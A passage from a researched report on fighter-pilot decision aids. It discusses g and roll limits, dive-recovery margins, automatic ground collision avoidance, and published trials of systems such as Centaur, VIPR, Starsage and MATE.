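Under high positive g, blood drains from the pilot's head towards the legs. Vision narrows, and the pilot may lose consciousness. Negative g pushes blood towards the head, and people tolerate much less of it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the usual human limits as about 9 g positive and 3 g negative. The filter therefore needs a separate limit for each direction. It might allow a pilot to roll upside down and pull towards the ground at 5 g, but not to push the nose down into the same path at minus 5 g.

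How quickly g builds up matters as well as its peak. The body needs several seconds to raise its blood pressure in response, so a pilot usually tolerates a load better when it builds up gradually. A filter that checks only the peak would treat a turn that reaches 8 g in one second the same as one that takes four. With an illustrative limit of 3 g per second, going from 1 g to 8 g takes about 2.3 seconds. The software then has to predict the path using this slower build-up, which brings the nose round later than an immediate 8 g would.

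Exceeding the limit can incapacitate a pilot for much longer than the turn lasts. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts total incapacity after a g-induced blackout at 28 seconds. NOWnews reports that a Taiwanese F-16 pilot blacked out during a high-g manoeuvre in December 2025 and the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. The pilot came round after repeated radio calls from a wingman and flew home.

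Tolerance to g also varies between pilots, and from day to day in the same pilot. The aircraft's structural limit does not protect the pilot, because many fighters can pull more g than a tired pilot can withstand. An aid could let each pilot set a lower limit before take-off, but it would still not detect an anti-g suit failure in flight.

### Paladin's two bank filters

For most of a dogfight, Paladin tries different bank angles and excludes those that the aircraft cannot maintain or cannot reach in time. Paladin flew simulated aircraft itself, so these tests do not allow for the time a pilot would need to read its advice.

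Each of its candidate manoeuvres specifies a load factor and the direction in which the flight path should curve. That direction differs from the tilt of the wings because gravity also bends the path. In a level 2 g turn, for example, the wings bank at 60 degrees but the path curves horizontally.

The test for maintainable banks checks whether lift and gravity can combine to bend the path in the chosen direction. Suppose an aircraft in level flight pulls only half a g. Its lift is half its weight, so at any bank angle the combined force of lift and gravity points within 30 degrees of straight down. Paladin therefore removes every half-g candidate that would curve upwards or sideways. Above 1 g, lift is stronger than gravity, so every direction passes.

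Chappell and colleagues derived this test from the assumptions behind Paladin's predictions. Those predictions leave out thrust, so the test does too. When an aircraft's nose points well above its flight path, the engine provides some upward force, and the test could exclude a manoeuvre that this force makes possible. Another assumption is that the aircraft pulls rather than pushes, which excludes some manoeuvres that are flyable but that Paladin cannot evaluate.

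The test for reachable banks calculates how far the aircraft can roll in the time available. An aircraft takes a moment to reach its highest roll rate, so Paladin treats the roll rate as approaching its maximum along a curve that flattens out. Adding up the roll over time gives

change = p_max × t + τ × (p_max − p_0) × (exp(−t/τ) − 1)

Here p_max is the highest roll rate in the chosen direction, p_0 is the current roll rate and t is the time. The time constant τ is how long the aircraft takes to close about 63% of the gap between the two rates. Suppose p_max is 100 degrees per second, τ is 0.5 seconds, and the aircraft is not rolling at first and has one second to roll. It would roll 100 degrees if it could start at full rate, but because its roll rate takes time to build, it rolls only about 57. Paladin would therefore remove any bank angle more than 57 degrees from the current one.

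If the same aircraft is already rolling the other way at 60 degrees per second, it can change its bank by only 31 degrees in the chosen direction. The time available has an even larger effect: an aircraft that starts with no roll rate can change its bank by 18 degrees in half a second and by about 350 in four seconds, which is enough to reach any bank. With these invented figures, the test would remove no options in a neutral situation, where Paladin predicts four seconds ahead, but would remove most of them near the ground, where it predicts only half a second ahead.

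A bank just inside the limit still causes a prediction error, because the aircraft reaches it only at the end of the period, while Paladin predicts the path as if it curved in the chosen direction from the start. The limit also has to be lower when the software is advising a pilot. If the pilot takes half a second to respond, only half of a one-second period remains, so the reachable change in bank falls from 57 degrees to 18.

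An aircraft that pulls hard flies at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air), which limits how fast it can roll. As Paladin moves from hard turns to gentle ones, the aircraft can reach more bank angles but maintain fewer. At each load level, Paladin first tests the bank angle that turns the aircraft towards the opponent, then tests others in 5-degree steps, up to 15 degrees to either side. It stops once a fixed number of manoeuvres have passed the filter, so it may never test the gentlest turns. If the filter removes a hard turn, a gentler one can take its place.

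Many programs that learn to dogfight have no roll limit. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024) describes the usual simplified aircraft model, in which the bank angle can change instantly. With the roll figures above, a reversal from 80 degrees of left bank to 80 degrees of right bank takes about 2.1 seconds. In that time, an opponent turning at 20 degrees per second changes heading by 42 degrees. An aid trained on the simplified model could therefore recommend a reversal that the pilot completes too late. Han and colleagues trained their own program, which flies pilotless aircraft, on a fuller simulation of the F-16.

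### Why a pilot needs more height than an autopilot

A filter for dives has to work out how much height a recovery would take, because an aircraft can be above the ground and still be too low to pull out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but cannot brake in time.

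If the speed stays constant, the height lost in pulling out of a dive is approximately

V² / (g × (n − 1)) × (1 − cos(dive angle))

where V is the speed and n the load factor. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second needs about 110 metres to level out at 6 g. In the same dive it loses 100 metres every second, so a pilot who begins the pull one second late needs almost twice the height. A pilot may also pull less hard than the software assumed.

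| Who recovers from the dive | Height lost before the pull | Height lost in the pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, immediately, 6 g | 0 m | 110 m | 110 m |
| Pilot, 1 second late, 6 g | 100 m | 110 m | 210 m |
| Pilot, 1 second late, 4 g | 100 m | 180 m | 280 m |
| Pilot, 2 seconds late, 4 g | 200 m | 180 m | 380 m |

If the aircraft is also banked at 90 degrees, it first has to roll its wings level, which takes about 1.4 seconds and another 140 metres with the roll figures used above. A filter that allowed 150 metres, based on an autopilot's wings-level recovery, would lead a pilot into the ground in the three other cases in the table. But a filter that allowed 400 metres would hide low manoeuvres that an autopilot could fly safely. An aid that can both advise and fly therefore needs two margins.

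Paladin calculates a dive recovery angle, the steepest dive from which an immediate pull-up would still work. It first estimates how long the aircraft needs to roll level and how much height it will lose while doing so. It then looks up the angle for that height and the current speed in a table its designers made from a detailed simulation.

Based on this calculation, Paladin adds three pull-ups to the list of candidates if the aircraft is below 5,000 feet, is diving more steeply than the recovery angle, or will be within four decisions. One pull-up goes straight up and the other two lean 10 degrees to either side. If the aircraft has to roll more than 15 degrees to begin one, Paladin limits the angle of attack to 10 degrees so that the roll is quick. The normal combat manoeuvres stay on the list because a program that could only climb whenever it was low would be easy to beat.

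### Removing, penalising, overriding and capping

Removing manoeuvres before ranking works best for physical limits. It saves the time spent predicting and scoring manoeuvres the aircraft cannot fly, and ensures that high scores on other criteria cannot bring them back. But a sharp limit treats a bank 56 degrees away as possible and one 58 degrees away as impossible, although the roll-rate estimate is hardly that accurate. The filter can also remove every manoeuvre, leaving the pilot without advice in the most dangerous situation. Paladin's extra pull-ups reduce that risk near the ground.

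A score penalty moves a dangerous manoeuvre down the list without removing it. The Adaptive Maneuvering Logic, for example, deducts 13 points for flying below 300 feet. If every candidate goes below 300 feet, they all lose 13 points and the program still picks the best of them. This is sensible for a height rule because 250 feet is better than 50, though the program would need a graded penalty to tell those two apart. A penalty is a poor way to deal with a turn that the wings cannot produce, because the score is based on a path the aircraft cannot follow and is therefore meaningless.

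Some programs use rules that override the ranking. Han and colleagues' rule-based opponent climbs when it is below 1,000 metres and flies straight to regain speed when it is slower than Mach 0.3 (0.3 times the speed of sound). It checks these two rules before evaluating escape or attack. Such rules are easy to understand and test, and they work even if the scoring function is badly wrong.

The protection rules also make an aircraft predictable. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program against an opponent that followed them, and it learned a tactic called "Dive and Chase". It flies low, waits for the opponent to climb away from the ground, and attacks from behind. The best trained program won 54% of simulated fights and lost 30.5% against an opponent without any of the special rules. Against an opponent that followed the two protection rules, it won 70.75% and lost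 15.25%. Some of the difference may arise because the program had trained against the rules. An enemy who noticed that a pilot's aid always advised a climb at 1,000 metres could exploit the pattern in the same way.

The flight controls can cap a manoeuvre after it has been chosen, whether by the pilot or the software. The simplest cap is a hard clamp. If the pilot asks for 10 g and the limit is 9 g, the aircraft pulls 9 g. A smooth clamp reduces the command gradually as it approaches the limit, which avoids a sudden change but also reduces commands that were already safe. The hyperbolic tangent, one of the functions Hobbs and colleagues list, turns a command for 50% of the maximum into 46% and a command for 100% into 76%.

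Conventional flight controls limit quantities such as load factor, angle of attack and roll rate, and vary these limits with speed and other conditions. Altunkaya, Çatak and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft*, write that working out the limits takes a great deal of analysis and flight testing. They add that an aircraft can stay within each limit and still go out of control, because pitching, rolling and yawing affect one another.

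The alternative from Altunkaya and colleagues calculates how much control the aircraft has left at each moment. Suppose a tail surface can move at 60 degrees per second and the program runs 100 times a second. The surface can move at most 0.6 degrees before the next update, or less if it has nearly reached its stop. The program uses these limits for all the control surfaces to work out which turning forces the aircraft can produce next. If those forces are not enough to keep control, it reduces the pilot's command. In simulations of a modified F-16, this allowed a much larger range of stable manoeuvres than conventional limits did. They have not reported a flight test.

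*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a system called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path and checks that the aircraft would end up in a condition that the backup can maintain. Suppose the aircraft must stay above 1,000 metres and is at 1,210 metres in the 30-degree dive described above. A 6 g pull would take it down to 1,100 metres, so the margin is 100 metres. If the dive continues for one more second, the margin falls to zero.

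As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. If the pilot commands 1 g and the backup commands 6 g, an equal mix is 3.5 g. The pilot notices no intervention when the margin is large, and the software takes over gradually as it shrinks. Singletary and colleagues tested g limits, height limits and a boundary on the map in 14 scenarios over five flights, and the pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits. They report that the system enforced the limits in every test. The evidence comes from a real aircraft but few flights, and it concerns software that changes the pilot's commands rather than advising the pilot.

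A decision aid needs the same limits as the flight controls, including any that change during the flight. If the aid recommends an 8 g turn and the flight controls allow only 7 g, the aircraft flies a wider turn than the one the aid ranked highest.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The best-known system that overrides a fighter pilot is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Auto GCAS takes over the controls but plays no part in choosing tactics, so it is not a tactical decision aid. However, it solves the ground-clearance problem in real aircraft and has a much longer record than any aid described so far.

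Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an early success of Auto GCAS. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Neither the aircraft's voice warnings nor three increasingly urgent radio calls from the instructor had brought a recovery by the time Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, an aircraft at 17,000 feet would reach sea level in about 19 seconds, well within the 28 seconds of incapacity that Altunkaya and Özkol cite, so advice alone could not have saved this pilot.

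Such a system must avoid nuisance interventions, which are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and interrupting them would spoil an attack and give them a reason to switch the system off. Altunkaya and Özkol say that to avoid being a nuisance, a recovery must start late enough that the aircraft just reaches a set buffer above the ground, and must use the strongest command allowed.

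In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a 5 g recovery uses about 140 metres of height and a 3 g recovery about 270. A system limited to 3 g would therefore have to step in 1.3 seconds earlier, when many pilots would still be planning to pull up themselves. But waiting until the last moment leaves less room for error in the map, the measured height or the predicted pull.

Auto GCAS must also do no harm. According to Altunkaya and Özkol, this means the recovery must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft, must not cause a loss of control, and must let the pilot intervene. Their design checks its commands against limits on angle of attack, load factor and bank. In simulation, it recovered from 849 of 850 random dives.

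The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests of the system now in service ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups, with no failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the US government's highest count of saves, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and the government's page may be missing the most recent save. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as Lockheed Martin in December 2026, and that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s.

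These figures are good evidence that the system saves lives, since each save is an aircraft that would otherwise probably have hit the ground. They exclude nuisance interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the same laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

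More air arms are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Older aircraft can be hard to convert. NOWnews explains that Taiwan's F-16s have analogue flight controls, while Auto GCAS needs digital ones, so engineers had to develop a hybrid flight computer. In January 2026, Taiwan's defence minister hoped to start fitting the system by the end of that year and finish by the end of 2027.

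### When the aircraft model is wrong

Every limit in the filter comes from a model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee calculated from a model no longer holds if the real system behaves very differently. A wrong model can cause a decision aid to exclude manoeuvres the aircraft could fly or to allow ones it could not.

One error is to offer a manoeuvre that the aircraft cannot fly. Suppose the software assumes that a fighter stalls at 70 metres per second, but the aircraft weighs 20% more than that figure assumes. At 200 metres per second, the software offers an 8 g turn, but the wings can produce only 6.8 g. The aircraft turns at about 19 degrees per second instead of 22. After four seconds, its nose is about 14 degrees short of the predicted heading, even if it loses no speed. In a dogfight, the pilot could miss a shot or give the opponent one. The same kind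 of error in a dive recovery could kill the pilot.

The other error is to exclude a manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. If the software still assumes the heavier weight after the pilot has burned the fuel and fired the missiles, it removes every turn above 6.8 g, although the aircraft can now pull 8.2 g. Suppose the pilot needs 7.5 g to evade an incoming missile. The software would report that no turn will work, and the pilot might eject or turn the wrong way when a 7.5 g turn would have been enough.

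Pilots are much more likely to notice the first error, because they feel the aircraft failing to turn as promised. They get no such sign when a manoeuvre is missing from the screen. The software could reveal some of these cases by showing the best option it removed and the limit it applied, such as "8 g turn: too heavy". A pilot who knew the tanks were nearly empty would then see that something was wrong. The message takes up display space and time to read, so it suits long-range combat better than a dogfight.

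The right margin depends on how serious each error would be. A small margin on the lift limit is reasonable in a dogfight if the flight controls prevent a stall, because the worst result is usually a slower turn than expected. The margin for ground clearance should be much larger. Damage makes any margin hard to choose, because the software can calculate the aircraft's weight from the remaining fuel and stores but may have no measurement of how much lift a damaged wing has lost.

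Software could correct its limits during the flight by comparing predictions with results. If the wings reach their maximum lift at 6.8 g and 200 metres per second, the level stalling speed at that height must be about 77 metres per second rather than the assumed 70, and the software can update its model. This works when the model overestimates what the aircraft can do, but if the model underestimates it, the filter keeps removing hard turns that are feasible. A pilot who follows the advice never flies those turns, so the software never gets the measurements needed to correct the model.

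## What has been tried with pilots, and what did it show?

Engineers may run trials with pilots to find out whether the software works on the aircraft, whether its advice is correct or whether pilots like using it. To find out whether an aid helps, they have to compare how pilots fight with and without it in the same situations, because a pilot who wins six of ten simulated fights with an aid might have won six without it. Few published trials include that comparison, and in several of them the software flew the aircraft itself at least part of the time.

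### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate, a US programme that ran from 1986 to 1992, tried to help a fighter pilot with most of the decisions in a mission. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes it as a network of cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules and facts collected from specialists. DARPA, which paid for the programme and managed it jointly with an Air Force laboratory, also wanted a demanding application on which to test new technologies such as speech processing and parallel computing. David S. (2013) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Became Reality* that Lockheed planned its proposal at a meeting of expert-system builders, user-interface designers and staff from Skunk Works, its advanced projects division.

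*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a system with two assessment modules, two planning modules and a pilot interface. The situation assessment module works out what is happening outside the aircraft, and the system status module monitors the aircraft itself. A tactics planner responds to immediate threats, while a mission planner adjusts the rest of the flight. The interface selects what to show the pilot.

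An invented example shows why the modules have to work together. Two hostile fighters appear on the planned route, and the tactics planner proposes a detour on afterburner, which burns 5 kg of fuel per second. The system status module shows 3,000 kg of fuel on board, and the mission planner calculates that the flight home needs 2,200 kg. That leaves 800 kg, enough for 160 seconds of afterburner. If the detour takes three minutes, it conflicts with the mission planner's fuel requirement, and the software has to resolve the conflict or explain it to a pilot who has very little time to read.

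The interface must also infer what the pilot is trying to do. For this, the developers used a plan-goal graph, a diagram that links each goal to the plans that could achieve it, and each plan to smaller goals and actions. A turn away from the enemy could be part of a plan to escape a missile or a plan to go home. If the pilot also releases decoys, escape is the more likely explanation, and the interface can show the missile's direction before the fuel calculation. If the inference is wrong, the interface shows the less useful information first.

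The developers had to reconcile differing design requirements and find effective ways to communicate with each other and to pass information between modules. Even one word defined differently in two modules can lead to bad advice. Suppose the assessment module labels every hostile aircraft a threat, but the tactics planner uses "threat" only for an aircraft that can already shoot. The planner will then recommend escapes that the pilot does not need.

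The developers evaluated the Pilot's Associate in laboratory simulations. AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO research conference held that May, opens with a review by Edward Gliatti of the US Air Force's Wright Laboratories. He wrote that pilot aids such as the Pilot's Associate still existed only in the laboratory and lacked electronics that could run them in real time on an aircraft. He also thought engineers would have to introduce such aids gradually to win pilots' confidence. His review gives no figures for how pilots performed with the Pilot's Associate.

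A smaller US programme, Adaptive Tactical Navigation, came closer to being useful, and Gliatti attributes this to its small size and limited complexity. Errors accumulate when a system's modules depend on one another. If five modules are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right at once only 77% of the time.

Europe had similar projects at the same stage. Gliatti groups the Pilot's Associate with Britain's TACAID, a knowledge-based system for tactical decisions, and a French expert system meant to assess performance in real time aboard a combat aircraft. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* sets out the aims of a later German project. Its designers argued that conventional automation copes well with routine skills, such as holding altitude, but can offer little more than planning calculations when a crew faces an unfamiliar problem. They wanted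 software that could work out the crew's goals and use them to interpret the flight. Like the plan-goal graph, this approach depends on inferring what the pilot intends.

The US Army took the approach further with helicopters, in a five-year research contract worth $80 million. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes the resulting Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, whose cockpit displays rearranged themselves to suit the crew's current task. The paper's evidence is pilots' subjective ratings after simulated missions. Such ratings can show whether pilots will tolerate a display that changes by itself, but pilots may also like an aid that makes no difference to a mission's outcome.

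### Centaur on the Gripen E

In May and June 2025, Helsing's program Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea, carrying out the manoeuvres itself and advising the pilot when to fire. Helsing (2025) states that Centaur had full control of the aircraft once the pilot switched it on, and that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. The missiles were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

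The flights were part of Project Beyond, which Sweden's defence procurement agency funds. The main goal was to develop such a program and fly it in an ordinary production fighter within six months, according to *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a set of slides by Saab's head of advanced programmes. The secondary goal was to find out whether it could beat a human in real combat manoeuvres beyond visual range. The team met the main goal, starting on 1 January and making the first flight on 28 May. By contrast, the US Air Force used an experimental aircraft, the X-62A, when it flew software against a crewed F-16 in 2023.

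In the basic scenario, two aircraft armed with missiles fight inside a fixed area, and each receives information from a radar aircraft outside that area. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists Centaur's inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders. Centaur uses these inputs to navigate, manoeuvre, engage targets and communicate with other aircraft.

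Press reports disagree about which flights were against a real aircraft. Felstead puts all three flights on 28 May, against a crewed Gripen D. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two took place in a simulator. The companies' statements settle most of the disagreement. Saab (2025) describes three flights with Centaur in a Gripen E, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June, and mentions the Gripen D only for the third. Helsing gives the same dates and mentions a second Gripen flown by a human, but does not say which flights it joined.

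All three were therefore real flights, but only the third definitely had a real opponent. The first two may have used a simulated one, which would explain Shephard's version. Shephard also writes that the pilot followed Centaur's commands, which implies the pilot was flying, but both companies state that the aircraft gave control to Centaur.

During the third flight, the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angles between the aircraft. It also cut off Centaur's data from command and control. Saab describes this as a test of robustness but does not report how much worse Centaur did without the data.

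Helsing trained Centaur through reinforcement learning and self-play. Nilsson describes a weekly cycle in which Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, Saab tried it in a Gripen simulator, and the results went back to Helsing. Each version gained about 30 years of virtual experience. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, told reporters that the version that flew had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours.

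These figures are hard to interpret because a "year" could mean a year of continuous flight or the hours a pilot flies in a year. Fifty years would be about 438,000 hours in the first case and 10,000 in the second, assuming the pilot flies 200 hours a year. Either total measures how much practice the program had, not how well it fights.

The only published result appears near the end of Nilsson's slides, where the answer to "Who won?" is "50/50…in May". The slides don't include the number of engagements or the definition of a win. The result is dated May, without explanation, although the flight against the Gripen D took place in June, so the figure may include simulated fights. If the sides had fought ten times and won five each, Centaur's true chance of winning could be from about 19% to 81%. With 100 fights split evenly, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%.

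The aircraft were also unequal. The Gripen D is an older two-seat version of the fighter, so the results partly reflect the difference in equipment. A stricter test would have had the pilots and the software swap aircraft. An even score is compatible with Helsing's claim that Centaur has "human-level capabilities", but it is weak support because the number of fights is unknown. Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, told reporters that some pilots would still have a chance against such software, but that this would "change fast".

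The firing cue is the part of the trial in which the software advises the pilot. Neither company reports how many cues were well timed, how often the pilot followed them or how quickly the pilot responded. If two fighters are closing at 600 metres per second and a pilot spends two seconds checking a cue, the aircraft will be 1.2 km closer at firing than the software intended. That may be harmless near the outer limit of the missile's range but serious near the edge of the enemy's no-escape zone.

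The pilot also had more time to check the cue than a pilot flying the aircraft would have had. Johan Segertoft, the head of Saab's Gripen business, argues that the software frees "brain power" for other decisions. Jennings (2025), in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, describes lower workload as a goal of Saab's wider software effort. A lower workload is plausible when the software flies the aircraft, although the pilot then has to supervise it. Saab and Helsing have not reported any workload measurements.

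### Saab's own agents

In November 2026, Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agents in a Gripen E. According to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, an agent controlled the aircraft during long-range combat scenarios. Saab says its agents could support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside. The flights tested the software as a pilot, so its use as an adviser is still a proposal.

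NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, a Russian summary of a report by the trade publication FlightGlobal, adds that Saab had been developing its agents for two years. The work therefore overlapped with the Centaur flights, which took place under an 18-month contract. The summary also mentions practice at suppressing air defences. UA.News' *Saab unveils AI agents for future aviation projects*, which relays a different report, says most tests so far have involved combat beyond visual range. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives the number of flights, the opponents or the results.

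Saab trains the agents in its AI Fighter Pilot Academy, a set of simulations and tools for training and evaluation. Peter Nilsson said that one hour of simulated training on the company's new computing system could equal a billion hours of human flying. That is about 114,000 years, compared with the 50 years claimed for Centaur. More practice can expose an agent to rarer situations, but only if the simulator includes them, so an agent whose simulated opponents never jam its radar would learn nothing about jamming.

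The timing is also vague. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects the technology to enter "operational testing or use within months". Testing is more likely, because the Russian summary names the Gripen test squadron as the next step. In Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen*, Nilsson said the harder question was how to turn successful flights into a reliable capability that can keep learning and stay relevant.

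### VIPR

VIPR, the Johns Hopkins APL prototype, is designed to work more closely with the pilot. APL calls its three roles peer, wingman and "cognitive support assistant". The pilot can give it spoken commands, and it can switch between flying and assisting during a simulated fight.

Three kinds of neural network make this possible. The first learns to estimate, as probabilities, what a pilot has observed, believes and intends. The second represents the aircraft in a fight as points joined by links, which helps it predict manoeuvres that several opponents fly together. The third can handle a changing number of aircraft, whereas many networks need a fixed-size input and would have trouble when a new opponent appeared.

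Suppose a missile warning has been on the screen for three seconds and the pilot has not turned. The pilot may have missed it, or may have seen it and decided to hold course a little longer. Before interrupting, VIPR has to estimate how likely each is. If missing a real warning is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary interruption, VIPR should interrupt whenever the chance that the pilot has missed the warning exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At a chance of 10%, it should interrupt even though nine out of ten such interruptions would be unnecessary.

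Testing such alerts requires measuring what the pilot knows as well as what happens in the fight. Researchers could freeze the simulation without warning, ask the pilot where each opponent is, and compare the answers with VIPR's estimate. They could then check whether alerts lead pilots to notice more or just draw their attention from something else.

In June 2024, before the formal evaluation, the laboratory had only anecdotes to report. Former pilots on the team had left the simulator smiling. John Winder, who co-leads the project and has no pilot training, said that he survived "maybe eight seconds" unassisted, but could survive and win with VIPR. His account compares fights with and without the software, but it covers only one developer, who may have won because VIPR was flying.

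### Starsage

Air battle managers are controllers who follow a fight on radar and other sensors and talk to pilots by radio. In a US joint exercise in 2025, software called Starsage took over part of that job for pilots flying F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s. The published details come from Shubhi Mishra, chief executive of Raft, which developed the software. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon conducts first test of AI air battle manager with U.S. pilots* summarises Mishra's interview with Fox News Digital.

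The article describes two exchanges. In the first, pilots reported their progress, and Starsage checked their reports against its sensor feed and the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. It then confirmed that the required aircraft were airborne. In the second, pilots asked for an assessment of the threat, and Starsage described a "heavy" group of five adversary aircraft. ("Heavy" is radio shorthand for a group of three or more.)

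In both exchanges, the software supplied information and left the pilots to decide what to do, although the article's main claim is that pilots took direction from AI for the first time. Telling a pilot that five hostile aircraft are ahead is closer to a status display than to an order to turn left. The article gives no example of the software instructing a pilot to manoeuvre or attack, and no details of how human controllers supervised it. Mishra said that humans should stay in the loop for life-or-death decisions.

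Raft argues that the software is useful because a human controller has to help several pilots at once, while each pilot could have a separate Starsage agent. If four pilots ask for a threat picture at the same moment and one controller takes 20 seconds to answer each in turn, the last pilot waits a minute before the answer begins. In that time, opponents closing at 600 metres per second come 36 km nearer. Four software agents could prepare their answers simultaneously, although the pilots would need separate radio channels to hear them without interference.

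The company says Starsage is meant to cut response times from minutes to seconds. The article gives no response times from the exercise and doesn't report whether five was the correct number of aircraft. A faster response would be of little use if the software had counted one aircraft twice. A useful trial would record delays and errors for both Starsage and human controllers handling the same number of simultaneous requests.

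### MATE

MATE is a Brazilian program that answers pilots' tactical questions, asked in ordinary language, based on a manual. It runs without an internet connection, so an air force could use it with secret documents. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes how the program works and reports its first evaluation with fighter pilots.

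MATE cuts the manual into overlapping passages of 1,200 characters. A language model converts each passage into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the pilot's question. MATE selects the five passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and passes up to 4,000 characters of them to a second language model, which writes the answer. The first three passages take up 3,600 characters, so the second model receives only a third of the fourth passage and none of the fifth, even if the fifth contains the sentence needed to answer the question.

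Dantas could not publish secret doctrine, so he used a chapter about two fighters against one from Robert Shaw's *Fighter Combat*, a public manual from 1985. He wrote five questions, including one about the main weaknesses of the Fighting Wing, a formation in which one pilot follows and supports a leader. Three language models answered each question. Three Brazilian Air Force pilots, averaging 933 flight hours, then rated all 15 answers from 1 (very inadequate) to 5 (very adequate).

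The average ratings were 4.00 for Qwen 2.5, 4.13 for Llama 3.1 and 4.40 for Mistral NeMo. The difference between Llama and Mistral NeMo comes entirely from one question, about what a later formation called the Double Attack had changed, on which the three pilots gave Mistral NeMo a total of four more points. A single disputed answer could therefore have decided which of the two ranked higher, and Dantas warns that there are too few answers for statistical comparisons.

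Every pilot rated all three models' answers 3 on the question about the weaknesses of the Fighting Wing. Because the ratings were the same across models, Dantas suspects that MATE had retrieved the wrong passages or too little of the right ones. The pilots' general ratings are consistent with this, as they were lower for the relevance of the retrieved text (3.67) than for clarity (4.33).

These results do not show that MATE would help in combat, because the pilots judged written answers to questions about doctrine, and MATE received no information about an aircraft, an opponent or a missile. MATE can explain how two formations differ, but a pilot with a missile approaching needs to know immediately which way to turn. A fluent invented answer could also do more harm than a vague one. The evaluation did not test whether MATE follows its instruction to indicate when the manual has no answer,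 because all five questions had answers in the chapter.

The pilots gave MATE a perfect score of 5 for response time, but they were comparing it with looking up the answer in the book. That comparison suits a classroom or a planning room. In a cockpit, the pilot would also have to ask the question and take in the answer while flying. MATE has a voice module, but Dantas switched it off for the evaluation and describes it as too heavy for routine use in flight. The results support further work on MATE as an aid for studying, when a pilot has time to check an answer against the manual.

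### Comparing pilots with and without an aid

To isolate the effect of advice, a trial would need at least two groups of fights, one with pilots alone and one with the same pilots using the aid. A trial of a system like Centaur would need two more groups, one in which the pilot flies with only the firing cues and one in which the software also flies. Without the cue-only group, researchers could not tell whether a better result came from the timing of the shot or from the manoeuvres before it.

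Such a trial is much easier in a simulator than in the air. Suppose pilots win half their fights alone and 65% with an aid. Researchers would need about 170 fights with the aid and 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The 340 fights would take about 57 hours in a simulator at ten minutes each, or 57 flights in the air at six fights per flight. They should involve many pilots, since 340 fights by one person would mostly show how that person reacts to the aid. The order of aided and unaided fights should also vary, because pilots who always flew without the aid first might do better with it only through practice.

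The table covers the fighter systems in this section. The published accounts of the Project Overwatch flight and the Rattlesnaq simulator trials, described earlier, contain no such comparison either.

| System | Who took part, and where | What the account reports | Who reports it | Pilots with the aid compared with pilots without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's Associate | Laboratory simulation | Design and state of development | AGARD, Banks and Lizza | None in AGARD's review |
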